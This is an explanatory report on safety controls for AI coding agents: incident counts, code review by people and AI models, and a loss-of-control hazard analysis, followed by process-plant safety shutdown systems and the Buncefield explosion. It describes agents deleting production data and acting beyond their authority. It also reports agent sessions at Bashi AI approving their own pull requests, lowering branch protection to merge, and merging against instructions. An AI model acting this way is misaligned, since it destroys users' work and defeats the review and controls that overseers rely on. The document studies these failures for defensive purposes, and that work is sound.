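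Wang and colleagues also tested which changes reduced harm in the incidents that the models repeated most often. Without a change, each model caused harm in 85–98% of sessions. When the user's message restated the relevant rule, the models still caused harm in 67–80%. Harm fell further when each tool output was followed by a note naming both the danger and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions, and the other models in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the models caused harm in 83–98% of sessions.

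These results suggest that agents often cause damage because they do not recognise the danger. In 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, the agent never named the danger before acting, even though in 64 of them it had read output that revealed the danger. A freeze doesn't help when the agent treats running the tests as harmless. A written warning can alert the agent, but someone has to know about the danger to write it, and that person may be able to remove the danger just as easily.

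### Why the fixes were all in the environment

Each company's main fix was an environment control. Replit separated its databases, Amazon required a second person's approval, and Railway delayed deletion. All three fixes also protect against human error, such as a tired engineer running the wrong command.

The choice of fix is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies repair what they control. Railway, which hosts databases, could change its API but couldn't retrain Claude or rewrite Cursor's instructions. Amazon makes Kiro, but it had blamed a misconfigured role, so it had good reason to fix access. None of the companies has published a comparison between its fix and better instructions.

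The environment also had to permit each action for the incident to happen at all. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful deletion in a share $p$ of its tasks, and the environment lets a share $q$ of those attempts succeed. The rate of harm is then

$$h = p \times q$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and nothing in the environment stops the agent ($q=1$), harm occurs in one task in 10,000. The rate is the same if the agent attempts a deletion in one task in 100 and the environment stops 99% of attempts. The model's training and instructions prevent nearly all the harm in the first case, while the environment prevents most of it in the second. Reports of completed deletions look the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from them which kind of control prevents more harm.

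### Counting incidents

The three publicised cases are also a selected sample. Journalists prefer dramatic losses with a named victim and an apology generated by the agent, and few people write about an agent that followed a rule and stopped. Several research groups have tried to count failures more systematically.

Wang and colleagues collected public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues at the software company Anaconda, 2026) also draws on public reports. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is based on a search of GitHub pages where users report problems with AI coding tools and models. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of real coding sessions, so the number of sessions the failures came from is known.

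| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 199 agent incidents reported from January 2025 to October 2026 | 72 caused real harm outside tests, 62 of them without an attacker |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022 | 92 safety failures without an attacker, 87 of them with real harm |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 problem reports on GitHub | 547 safety failures, 170 of them with data loss |
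| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 coding sessions | 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse |

Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 harmful incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a drastic step without a confirmation or limit (21). Only seven incidents happened mainly because the agent broke an explicit rule. Al Hasan and Biswas found broken instructions or constraints in a much larger share of their cases (221 of 547), partly because they could give a case several labels, while Wang and colleagues assigned each incident a single cause.

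Collections of reports can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. Kumar and colleagues say theirs cannot be used to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. They left the performance of controls out of their statistics because the sources described it too rarely.

The reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could find and had to correct 76. Two contradicted their sources. In one, a headline attributed the deletion of a season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a "30-hour outage" and significant data loss. Crane's 30-hour figure was the time that had passed without an answer about recovery. The summary also does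 not mention that Railway later recovered the data.

Tang and colleagues come closest to giving a failure rate. They found 11 cases in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,870. At that rate, a company whose developers run 100 sessions a day would have one roughly every 19 days. In most of the 11, an agent went beyond what the developer had authorised, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or by rewriting Git history and deleting unsaved work.

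This estimate is rough. The researchers counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation, so they missed damage that nobody noticed or mentioned. The sessions came from developers who had made their logs public, and projects inside companies may differ. The researchers used a language model to rate the severity of each case, and its ratings matched those of the human experts in only 64% of a test sample.

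The same logs contain 16,118 cases in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted. In about 90% of them, the developer lost only time or trust. In conversations that showed how the problem ended, the developer nearly always had to point it out first. A badly named function can be corrected this way, but the correction would have come too late at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

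None of these studies counts how often a written rule stopped an agent from doing something harmful. This would be hard to count, because a session in which the agent behaves well looks much the same whether or not the rule mattered. Blocked attempts are easier to count, because a database server or hosting service can log each request it refuses. If companies published those logs along with the number of sessions, researchers could estimate how often agents attempt forbidden actions and compare agents with and without the written rule.

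## Review of agents' code by people and by other software

After the Kiro outage, Amazon began to require peer review for production access, much as a protected branch can require review before a merge. Review depends on judgment, and agents strain it because they can write changes much faster than people can read them.

### What reviewers can judge

Permission rules can't determine whether an agent's code is correct, wanted and safe, because that depends on what the finished program will do and what people want from it. Suppose the subscription company's agent has finished the feature that logs customers out after 30 idle minutes. The tests pass, and no rule forbids any of the edits. A reviewer might still notice that a customer who is active in one browser tab gets logged out because another tab is idle. The reviewer might know that many customers leave a long form open over lunch, so the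 company wouldn't want the feature in this form. Or the reviewer might see that the code hides the account page but leaves the session valid on the server, so a thief could still use it.

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) asked two engineers at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, when their reviews had made a difference. One had found that a test in an agent's pull request passed the automatic checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer. The other said that review mattered when the reviewer compared the change with something outside it, such as boundary values, and added little when the reviewer only read the changed lines. Both described useful review as testing more than reading, though they are only two people and Manji is their manager.

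### Approvals that no person may have made

GitHub's record of an approval shows which account gave it, but not whether a person examined the code. Manji, the startup's technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, and they acted through Manji's GitHub account. The startup was preparing for a security audit and wanted to use its repository to prove that a second person had approved every change.

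Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into main, not counting those by an automatic updating tool. Manji checked that each had a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's, both on the exact version merged and before the merge. All 263 did, but for 71 (27%), an agent session had submitted the only valid approval, using Manji's account. In some cases the session passed on Manji's decision, and in others it made the decision itself. Manji did not record which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a person accepted.

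The other 192 approvals came from the engineers' accounts. One engineer also used agents to read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the findings and made the decision. Manji notes that someone who reviews this way may miss whatever the agent missed.

GitHub's rule that the requester cannot approve its cloud agent's work depends on the agent having its own identity, which the agents at Bashi AI did not have. Manji's account could also change the branch protection, and agent sessions used it to do so before the October period. On 29 September, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions also failed to prevent merging in August, when an agent that Manji had told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

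Manji recommends giving agents separate identities, requiring approval from a human code owner, and letting only people change the protection settings. The company had not yet tried these measures. They would show whose account made the decision, but not how carefully that person reviewed the change. A gate also doesn't enforce conditions written in an approval. One engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", and both were merged into main without the required fix.

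### More changes than reviewers can read

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs ten agents and each opens six pull requests a day. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, the company needs

$$10 \times 6 \times 0.5 = 30 \text{ reviewer-hours a day}$$

Three reviewers can each spend four hours a day on reviews, or 12 hours in total. In that time, they can carefully review 24 of 60 changes.

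If the reviewers keep to their standard, the queue grows by 36 changes a day. After a five-day week, 180 changes are waiting, and clearing them would take seven and a half days even if the agents stopped submitting new ones. Some of the waiting changes will need new approvals because the code has changed in the meantime. In the last weeks of Manji's study, later commits cancelled approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests.

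If the company does not accept a queue, the reviewers have 12 minutes for each change. They may then read the agent's description, look at the parts that seem risky and trust the tests for the rest. The company could instead run only four agents, whose 24 changes a day would exactly fill the reviewers' time, but it would lose more than half of the output it wanted. The remaining option is to give some of the reviewing to another model.

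Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewing 30,000 changes a day at 30 minutes each would take 3,750 people four hours a day. Willison reports that people on the Claude Code team still review critical changes but that the team increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers". This saves time on the changes where human review matters least, provided the team recognises which changes are critical.

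Larger changes make the problem worse. Appajodu and Boyapati's *Scaling Code Reviews* reports that at the software company Salesforce, the amount of code rose by about 30%, pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines, and reviews took longer. At Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and incidents rose roughly in proportion, according to the company's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. Each change was apparently about as safe as before, but the company had more failures to deal with.

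### What happens to agents' pull requests

Studies conflict on whether people review agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the full pull-request histories of a sample of public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen to about 14%, close to the share for code written by people.

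That improvement depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. In 40.1% of cases, that developer was the only person who examined the agent's pull request, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The developer can catch real errors in the agent's work, but may still have the same misunderstanding of the task that shaped the agent's instructions.

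*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. Of the agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 57.6% were reviewed only by other agents, 34.3% by both people and agents, and 8.1% only by people. Of the people's pull requests with a recorded review, 25.2% were reviewed only by people. The two studies used different samples and definitions, and maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment.

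The evidence on speed is also mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merged several times faster than people's, while *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports a longer median time for agents.

Merge rates depend on who is able to merge code as well as on the code's quality. In five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, projects merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Among pull requests that a third party had approved, the rates were almost equal, at 95% for agents' and 96% for people's. Part of the overall gap arose because third parties approved agents' code less often (35% against 53%), and the rest came from people merging their own unapproved work. At the data company Airbyte, human authors merged 136 of their 145 unapproved pull requests themselves. The agents, nearly all of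 them a product called Devin, mostly had to wait for someone else to merge theirs.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

A second model can review the same change many times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Whether a model can replace a human reviewer depends on which faults it finds.

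*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CRBugBench, a collection of 1,000 old pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half only afterwards. The AI reviewer saw the project as it was at the time and was not told that there was a bug. It succeeded if a panel of three models judged that one of its top five comments described the bug.

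The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those people had missed, for an average of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97, so the invented company could have all 60 of its daily changes reviewed for about $178 a day.

The researchers calculate that people and the model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. They built the collection so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs and missed the other half. The model caught 64.2% of the missed half, which gives $50 + 64.2/2 = 82.1$. The gain would differ in a project with a different mix of bugs, but the model did find many bugs that human reviewers had missed. The benchmark does not show how many of the model's other comments were wrong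 or trivial, and Opus 5 made about six comments per review.

The models' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while the models were better at finding severe bugs.

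AI reviewers do far worse at judging what a project should require. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested them on 446 pull requests that changed agent instruction files. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about these changes, which experts had validated. Reviewers built on OpenCode, Claude and Codex raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. The scoring was strict, and these percentages leave out any useful comments that no person had made. Still, the human concerns were often about missing, outdated or unjustified rules, whereas AI comments were more often about formatting. A reviewer can recognize a bug because it conflicts with something the program evidently has to do, but can't tell from an instruction file alone that one of its rules should not exist.

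A model can also find a fault and approve the change anyway. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes at its high effort setting, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. It may have treated the faulty behaviour as outside the task's requirements. A gate that only counts approvals would merge all 28 changes, but a person who read the comments could stop some of them.

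Better prompts may help a little. Yang and colleagues improved detection by up to 5.8%, at 10% higher cost, with a prompt that encouraged the model to explore the code. More elaborate instructions are not necessarily better. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) first found that a structured review protocol fully identified two of eight known defects, while a simple prompt identified none. The difference almost disappeared when Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions with blind scoring. In a later preregistered test of 184 runs, the protocol did no better than a one-sentence prompt.

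### How an AI review affects the human reviewer

Many teams want a model to comment on code first and a person to decide. This works best if the person still looks for problems that the model missed. People often rely too much on a computer's advice, a tendency called automation bias. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code. Those who started from an AI review concentrated on the places it had flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere. Yang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, and add that the AI review increased the number of minor problems people found but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

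The design of the review page can strengthen this bias. According to GitHub, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, even where Copilot's approval doesn't count. A reviewer who is short of time sees that verdict near the top of the page. A team could reduce the effect by having reviewers write down any concerns before reading the AI's comments, though this makes the review take longer.

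### How open-source projects respond

Open-source maintainers have less control over their workload than companies do, because anyone can send them a pull request. A member of the technical committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted a 19,000-line change generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI contributions. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the written policies of 67 prominent projects and communities as of February 2026. Some ban AI contributions, some accept them on conditions such as disclosure, and others apply their existing quality standards to everyone. The sample was selected from projects with such policies, so it doesn't show how common each approach is.

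Banning AI-generated code could save the most review time, and some projects do so because they worry about the code's origin and licence, which reviewers can rarely determine. But a ban also excludes good contributions, and maintainers may not recognise AI-generated code if contributors don't disclose it. In researchers' tests, coding agents almost never refused banned work.

An honest contributor can tell maintainers in one sentence that AI was used, but the maintainers still have to review the code. Disclosure can also put honest contributors at a disadvantage if maintainers treat disclosed AI work with more suspicion. Some developers hide or play down their use of AI depending on how they expect a project to react, according to *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026).

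Applying the same quality standards to all code avoids disputes about who or what wrote it. It doesn't limit the number of pull requests, so maintainers have to reject poor ones quickly. Some projects have stopped taking outside pull requests, which protects the maintainers' time but shuts out newcomers who write their own code.

Gao and colleagues propose that contributors supply evidence before a maintainer spends time on a change. A file in the repository would define which parts of the project are risky, what evidence each kind of change needs and what a person must confirm. For example, a change to login code might need test results and a statement from someone who takes responsibility for the change. None of the 50 repositories the researchers audited had a complete system of this kind.

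In a test, 15 reviewers identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 tasks with the proposed materials and in 15 of 37 without them. This shows that the materials made the project's rules easier to apply, but not that they helped reviewers find more bugs. Contributors have to do extra work to prepare the evidence, and if their agents prepare it, maintainers have to check that it is true. A test result is easier to trust when it comes from the project's own servers than when an agent describes the result.

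### Hazard analysis of an AI company's coding agents

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have long studied how accidents happen even when every part of a system works as designed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies three methods from this tradition to coding agents inside an AI company, to find out how people could lose the ability to limit, check, undo or stop an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The company is a generic one, reconstructed from laws, research and AI developers' public documents.

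In **STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis)**, an analyst examines a description of how an organisation intends to run a system. The analyst checks whether each control has someone responsible for it, an action that person can take, and a way to find out whether the action worked. Any missing element counts as a finding.

**STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis)** starts with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst then asks how each command could cause harm, for example by coming too late, and what could lead to that.

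**FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)** describes work as a set of connected activities, such as writing code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent. The analyst asks how ordinary variations in several activities could combine to cause harm even if none of the activities fails.

The STECA analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Public documents describe human review before a merge, but do not show that reviewers have enough time for the volume of changes. Such a description would also fit the invented company with 30 hours of review work and 12 hours of reviewer time.

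Monitoring can also be too slow to prevent damage. The documents describe monitoring that runs 30 minutes behind an agent's actions. At Bashi AI, an agent merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. According to the STPA analysis, an order to stop an agent could therefore arrive after the damage, either because the warning waited in a queue or because the company's procedure for acting on it was slow. The monitor's risk rating might also reach the reviewer only after the merge, when it can help with cleanup but not with the decision to merge.

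The documents describe several mechanisms that enforce rules, including sandboxes, access controls and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes and updates the rules. Each exception to these rules may be reasonable, but if nobody reviews all the exceptions together, the agent can gradually gain far more access than anyone intended. Code review wouldn't reveal this, because reviewers look at one change at a time.

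The documents also authorize someone to expand a model's use by deploying it temporarily before an audit, but they name no one with the authority to reduce its use. In an emergency, staff might lose time working out who can make that decision.

The FRAM analysis suggests how safeguards could weaken together. The same teams set the rules for the agent, its sandbox, code review and monitoring. If they are under pressure to work faster, they may loosen all of these at once, and the layers then no longer back each other up. A new model could also behave differently from the one the company set up its monitoring for. Reviewers normally read the agent's explanation along with the code, so even careful reviewers may look to confirm the explanation instead of forming an independent view. AI reviewers in CRBugBench sometimes trusted misleading descriptions of a change, which offers some support for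 a similar effect in them.

Carlucci and colleagues identified possible hazards but did not observe failures. A company may have a rule owner or an emergency procedure that it has never published. FRAM in particular is meant for studying how people actually work, which public documents cannot show. Other analysts might also draw the system differently. The researchers therefore ask companies to track figures such as the number of agents' pull requests relative to reviewer capacity, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of sandbox exceptions. They suggest that companies publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because a list of exceptions would help an attacker.

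## Safety shutdown systems in process plants

The hazard-analysis methods that Carlucci and colleagues applied to coding agents come from industries such as chemical processing, where engineers expect some safeguards to fail and plan for it. Plants that make chemicals, refine oil or store fuel commonly have an automatic control system that runs the process and a separate automatic safety system that shuts it down if it becomes dangerous. Engineers estimate how often each safeguard will fail and check whether one fault could disable several of them.

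### Two systems for one vessel

Suppose a plant pumps a liquid into a closed vessel, where it reacts and gives off gas. The basic process control system reads the temperature, pressure and flow, and adjusts valves to keep production steady. If this system fails, the pressure may rise until the vessel bursts. The safety instrumented system has its own pressure sensor and its own valve on the feed pipe. It closes this valve only if the pressure passes a fixed limit.

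Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out how to build and maintain such systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. The current edition of the main part of IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017 (IEC, 2026). The requirements below come from the first edition of 2003, as reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009), but the later edition keeps the same basic approach. The standards are not laws, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* to check plants against them as good practice.

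IEC 61511 requires enough separation that a failure of the control system can't stop the safety system from working. This also applies to programming access, so an engineer who adjusts the control software to raise output should not be able to change the trip limit by accident.

The two systems may share a part, such as a sensor, but only if an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable. Sharing a pressure sensor is dangerous because one fault can cause an emergency and also prevent the safety system from detecting it. If the sensor reads too low, the control system keeps feeding the vessel, and the safety system does not stop the process. Some suppliers sell both systems as one integrated product. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, wrote guidance to help buyers check that such products still meet the requirement for separation.

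### An overpressure trip from sensor to valve

A trip is an automatic shutdown that starts when a measurement passes a limit. The one on this vessel has three parts:

- The sensor measures the pressure and sends it as an electric current, usually between 4 and 20 milliamps. Even the lowest pressure produces 4 milliamps, so a current of zero indicates a broken wire.
- The logic solver, often a small industrial computer, compares the signal with the limit. If the pressure is too high, it switches off the current to a small control valve on an air line.
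- The feed valve has a spring that pushes it shut and compressed air that holds it open. When the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve.

The valve therefore needs power to stay open but none to close. If the electricity fails, the air hose splits or someone cuts the cable, the feed stops. A valve that needed power to close could not shut off the feed if a fire burned through its cable. The plant also has a manual emergency stop that works without the logic solver. After a trip, the feed stays off until someone deliberately resets the system.

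A valve that fails closed stops production if its air hose splits, even when the process pressure is normal. Plants can reduce false shutdowns by fitting three sensors and shutting down only if at least two of them detect a hazard, so that one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

A spring can't protect against every fault. A valve that has rusted open will stay open when the air escapes. If a sensor sticks at a normal reading, the logic solver can't distinguish its signal from a steady pressure. According to HSE's *Control systems*, the valve or other device that carries out the action is often the least reliable part of a trip.

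In some processes, cutting the power doesn't make the plant safe. A reaction that produces its own heat may need emergency cooling or an injection of a chemical that slows it down. Such a plant needs backup supplies of electricity, water or air that are as dependable as the rest of the safety system.

### Probability of failure on demand

A demand is a situation in which a safeguard has to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the safeguard fails to act. If a shutdown system would fail in one of every 100 demands, its probability of failure on demand is 0.01, and it reduces the number of accidents by a factor of 100.

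IEC 61511 groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to less than 0.1 | More than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to less than 0.01 | More than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to less than 0.001 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 |

A trip that fails exactly one time in 100 is therefore at the top of SIL 1. The standard also defines SIL 4, but tells designers to avoid it where they reasonably can, for example by making the process itself safer. The bands apply to safeguards that act rarely, which HSE takes to mean no more than once a year. For safeguards that must work continuously, engineers use the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

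The level describes the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a company can't claim a SIL 3 trip by connecting a SIL 3-certified logic solver to a poor valve. The calculation mainly covers random equipment breakdowns. According to IEC 61511, engineers can judge many other causes, including design and software mistakes, only qualitatively, so the standard adds requirements on how teams develop and check the system. The 2003 edition prohibits artificial intelligence in systems that use certain general-purpose logic solvers for SIL 2 trips.

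### Multiplying the layers

A plant rarely relies on its safety shutdown system alone. Part 3 of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) includes a method called layer of protection analysis for estimating how often an accident will happen despite all the safeguards.

The analysis starts with an initiating event, here a control system failure that lets the pressure rise. Suppose this happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. That figure is realistic, because HSE doesn't let companies claim a rate below $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 a year, for an ordinary control system.

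The first safeguard is an alarm that tells an operator to close the feed valve by hand. HSE's typical figure for an operator in a well-designed system is one failure in ten. The second safeguard is the automatic trip, which fails one time in 100. An accident requires all three failures, so its expected frequency is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ a year}$$

That is one accident in 10,000 years for this vessel. A company with 200 similar vessels should still expect one about every 50 years.

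Engineers also use the calculation in reverse. If the company will tolerate no more than 0.0001 accidents a year, and the alarm reduces the risk by a factor of ten, the trip has to reduce it by another factor of 100.

The multiplication is valid only if each safeguard's chance of failure stays the same after the earlier failures. Suppose the alarm takes its reading from the control system's own pressure sensor, and the initiating event is that this sensor sticks. The alarm will then never sound. Its probability of failure is 1 instead of 0.1, and the expected frequency becomes

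$$0.1 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ a year}$$

Even if the operator is excellent, the plant's alarm adds no protection in this case, so the trip would have to be ten times as reliable to compensate.

Companies can't easily solve the problem by assuming that operators are more reliable. HSE lets them assume one operator failure in 100 at best, and only with exceptional care over the alarms, instructions and training. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* adds that if a company claims that an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold, the whole arrangement, including the operator, counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet IEC 61511.

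### What shared causes do to the calculation

Suppose the company fits a second trip like the first, with its own sensor, logic solver and valve. Each trip fails in one in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both trips fail in $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ of emergencies, or one in 10,000.

But the two trips may have more in common than their drawings suggest. The same technician may have set both sensors wrongly, or the same sticky residue may have blocked the pipes that lead to them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The usual way to estimate its effect is to assume that a share $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable both. If each safeguard fails with probability $p$, then

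$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance of two separate ones. If a tenth of the failures are shared, this gives

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.009^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.0011$$

The pair now fails in about one emergency in 1,000, roughly ten times the rate given by the simple multiplication. Almost all of these failures come from the shared causes. A third trip of the same kind would hardly help, because whatever disables two would probably disable the third.

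Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, looked for realistic values of $\beta$ by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and discussing the failures with the people who ran the equipment. Among the shutdown valves, 68 of the 279 dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed were part of a shared event. The researchers suggest a $\beta$ of 12% for these valves, compared with 5% in a 2013 industry handbook. Their values for all types of equipment range from 11% to 20%, compared with 5–7% in the handbook.

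For two valves that each fail one time in 100, raising $\beta$ from 5% to 12% changes the chance of a joint failure from about one in 1,700 to one in 780. Earlier calculations for such pairs may therefore have underestimated the chance of a joint failure by a factor of two. The installations differed widely, and some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment. The study compared similar components with each other, so its percentages don't apply directly to two different safeguards, such as an electronic trip and a mechanical relief valve.

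Using different kinds of safeguards is one of the main defences against a single fault disabling them all. A relief valve opens under the pressure of the gas, so it still works if a power cut or software error disables the trip. Plants can also buy equipment from different manufacturers and run cables along separate routes. But even very different devices can fail from the same cause. IEC 61511 gives the example of process material plugging both the relief valve and the trip's sensor.

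### Testing a trip that may wait years

A trip may go for years without being needed, and a fault in it can stay hidden all that time. A feed valve that has rusted open looks the same as one that is open because the pressure is normal. The longer a trip goes unchecked, the more likely it is to have such a fault, so plants periodically run proof tests to find hidden dangerous faults and repair them.

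If hidden faults occur at a low rate of $\lambda$ a year and the plant tests every $T$ years, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The average probability of failure on demand is then approximately

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With a rate of 0.02 faults a year and a yearly test, this is $0.02 \times 1 / 2 = 0.01$, as in the example. If the company tests the trip only every three years, the figure rises to 0.03, and the same equipment provides a third of the protection.

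The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose it finds only 90%, and the remaining 10% stay hidden until the company replaces the equipment after ten years. The faults that the test can find contribute 0.009, and the others contribute $0.002 \times 10 / 2 = 0.01$. The true figure is 0.019, almost twice what the company calculated.

HSE has observed that tests sometimes miss faults in this way. An engineer who feeds an artificial signal into the logic solver confirms that the valve closes, but not that the pipe to the sensor is clear. Raising the pressure to the trip limit would be a more complete test but could be dangerous. Some devices, such as canisters of powder that suppress an explosion, work only once, so testing them destroys them.

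IEC 61511 requires a written procedure for each test and a record of how the tester found and left the equipment. The condition in which it was found matters as much as the condition in which it was left. If a technician frees a stuck valve and records only that it now works, nobody will know that the trip had been out of action, and the company will keep using a failure rate that is too low.

### Bypasses and changes to the safety logic

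Testing a trip while the plant is running usually requires a bypass, which stops the trip from closing the valve. Operators may also want a bypass during start-up or when a faulty sensor keeps causing false trips.

Even a short bypass can add more to a trip's average probability of failure on demand than all its ordinary failures. If the trip on the vessel is bypassed for one week a year, it is unavailable 1.9% of the time, which raises that probability from 0.01 to about 0.029.

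IEC 61511 requires designers to minimise the need for bypasses while the plant runs, and to protect bypass switches with locks or passwords. An alarm or a procedure must make the operator aware of each bypass. The company must plan other measures to keep the plant safe during a bypass, and decide beforehand how the bypass will end. HSE also expects companies to review bypasses and record who authorised each one.

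If operators discover that a plant's only trip is broken, the plant may keep running during the repair only if other measures provide at least as much protection as the trip did. If the repair takes longer than the safety calculation assumed, the process has to go to a safe state, even if the delay is due to a missing spare part.

Changes to the safety logic follow a similar principle. Suppose the production team wants a higher pressure limit because the trip keeps stopping the plant. Under IEC 61511, nobody may start the change without authorisation. Engineers first have to work out whether and how it would affect safety. If it would, they go back to the earliest design step the change calls into question. For the pressure limit, that may mean rechecking how much pressure the vessel can withstand. A change to the logic normally requires a full proof test afterwards. Operators can't make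 such changes from their ordinary screens.

A change elsewhere in the plant can also make the trip inadequate. A more powerful feed pump could raise the pressure too high before the valve closes, even though nobody has changed the safety system. Engineers therefore have to review changes to the process and the control system as well.

Attackers have also targeted safety systems, as in the 2017 Triton case. Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC (2026), its requirements on deliberate attacks cover only the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers to other standards for security. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the new edition is expected in early 2027.

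### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

On 11 December 2005, a tank of petrol overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The petrol formed a vapour cloud that exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major accident hazards in England and Wales as the COMAH Competent Authority, produced the official account of the causes, *Buncefield*.

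Tank 912 had a gauge that showed the fuel level in the control room and set off three alarms at successively higher levels. Above these, a separate switch was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. At 3:05 in the morning, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. All three alarms depended on the gauge, so none sounded. The supervisors normally relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. The switch didn't work either, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time of the explosion, shortly after 6:00.

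The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody found the cause. Staff did not enter the failures in the electronic defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

The switch had failed because of the way people tested it. To check the alarm circuit, a technician raised a lever and then returned it to the horizontal position. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch was disabled. A padlock was meant to hold the lever in place, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made this clear. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and they installed the switch without it. A technician could therefore complete a successful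 test and leave the switch unable to work. According to an article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), maintenance tests showed a working switch while operating staff said it was not working.

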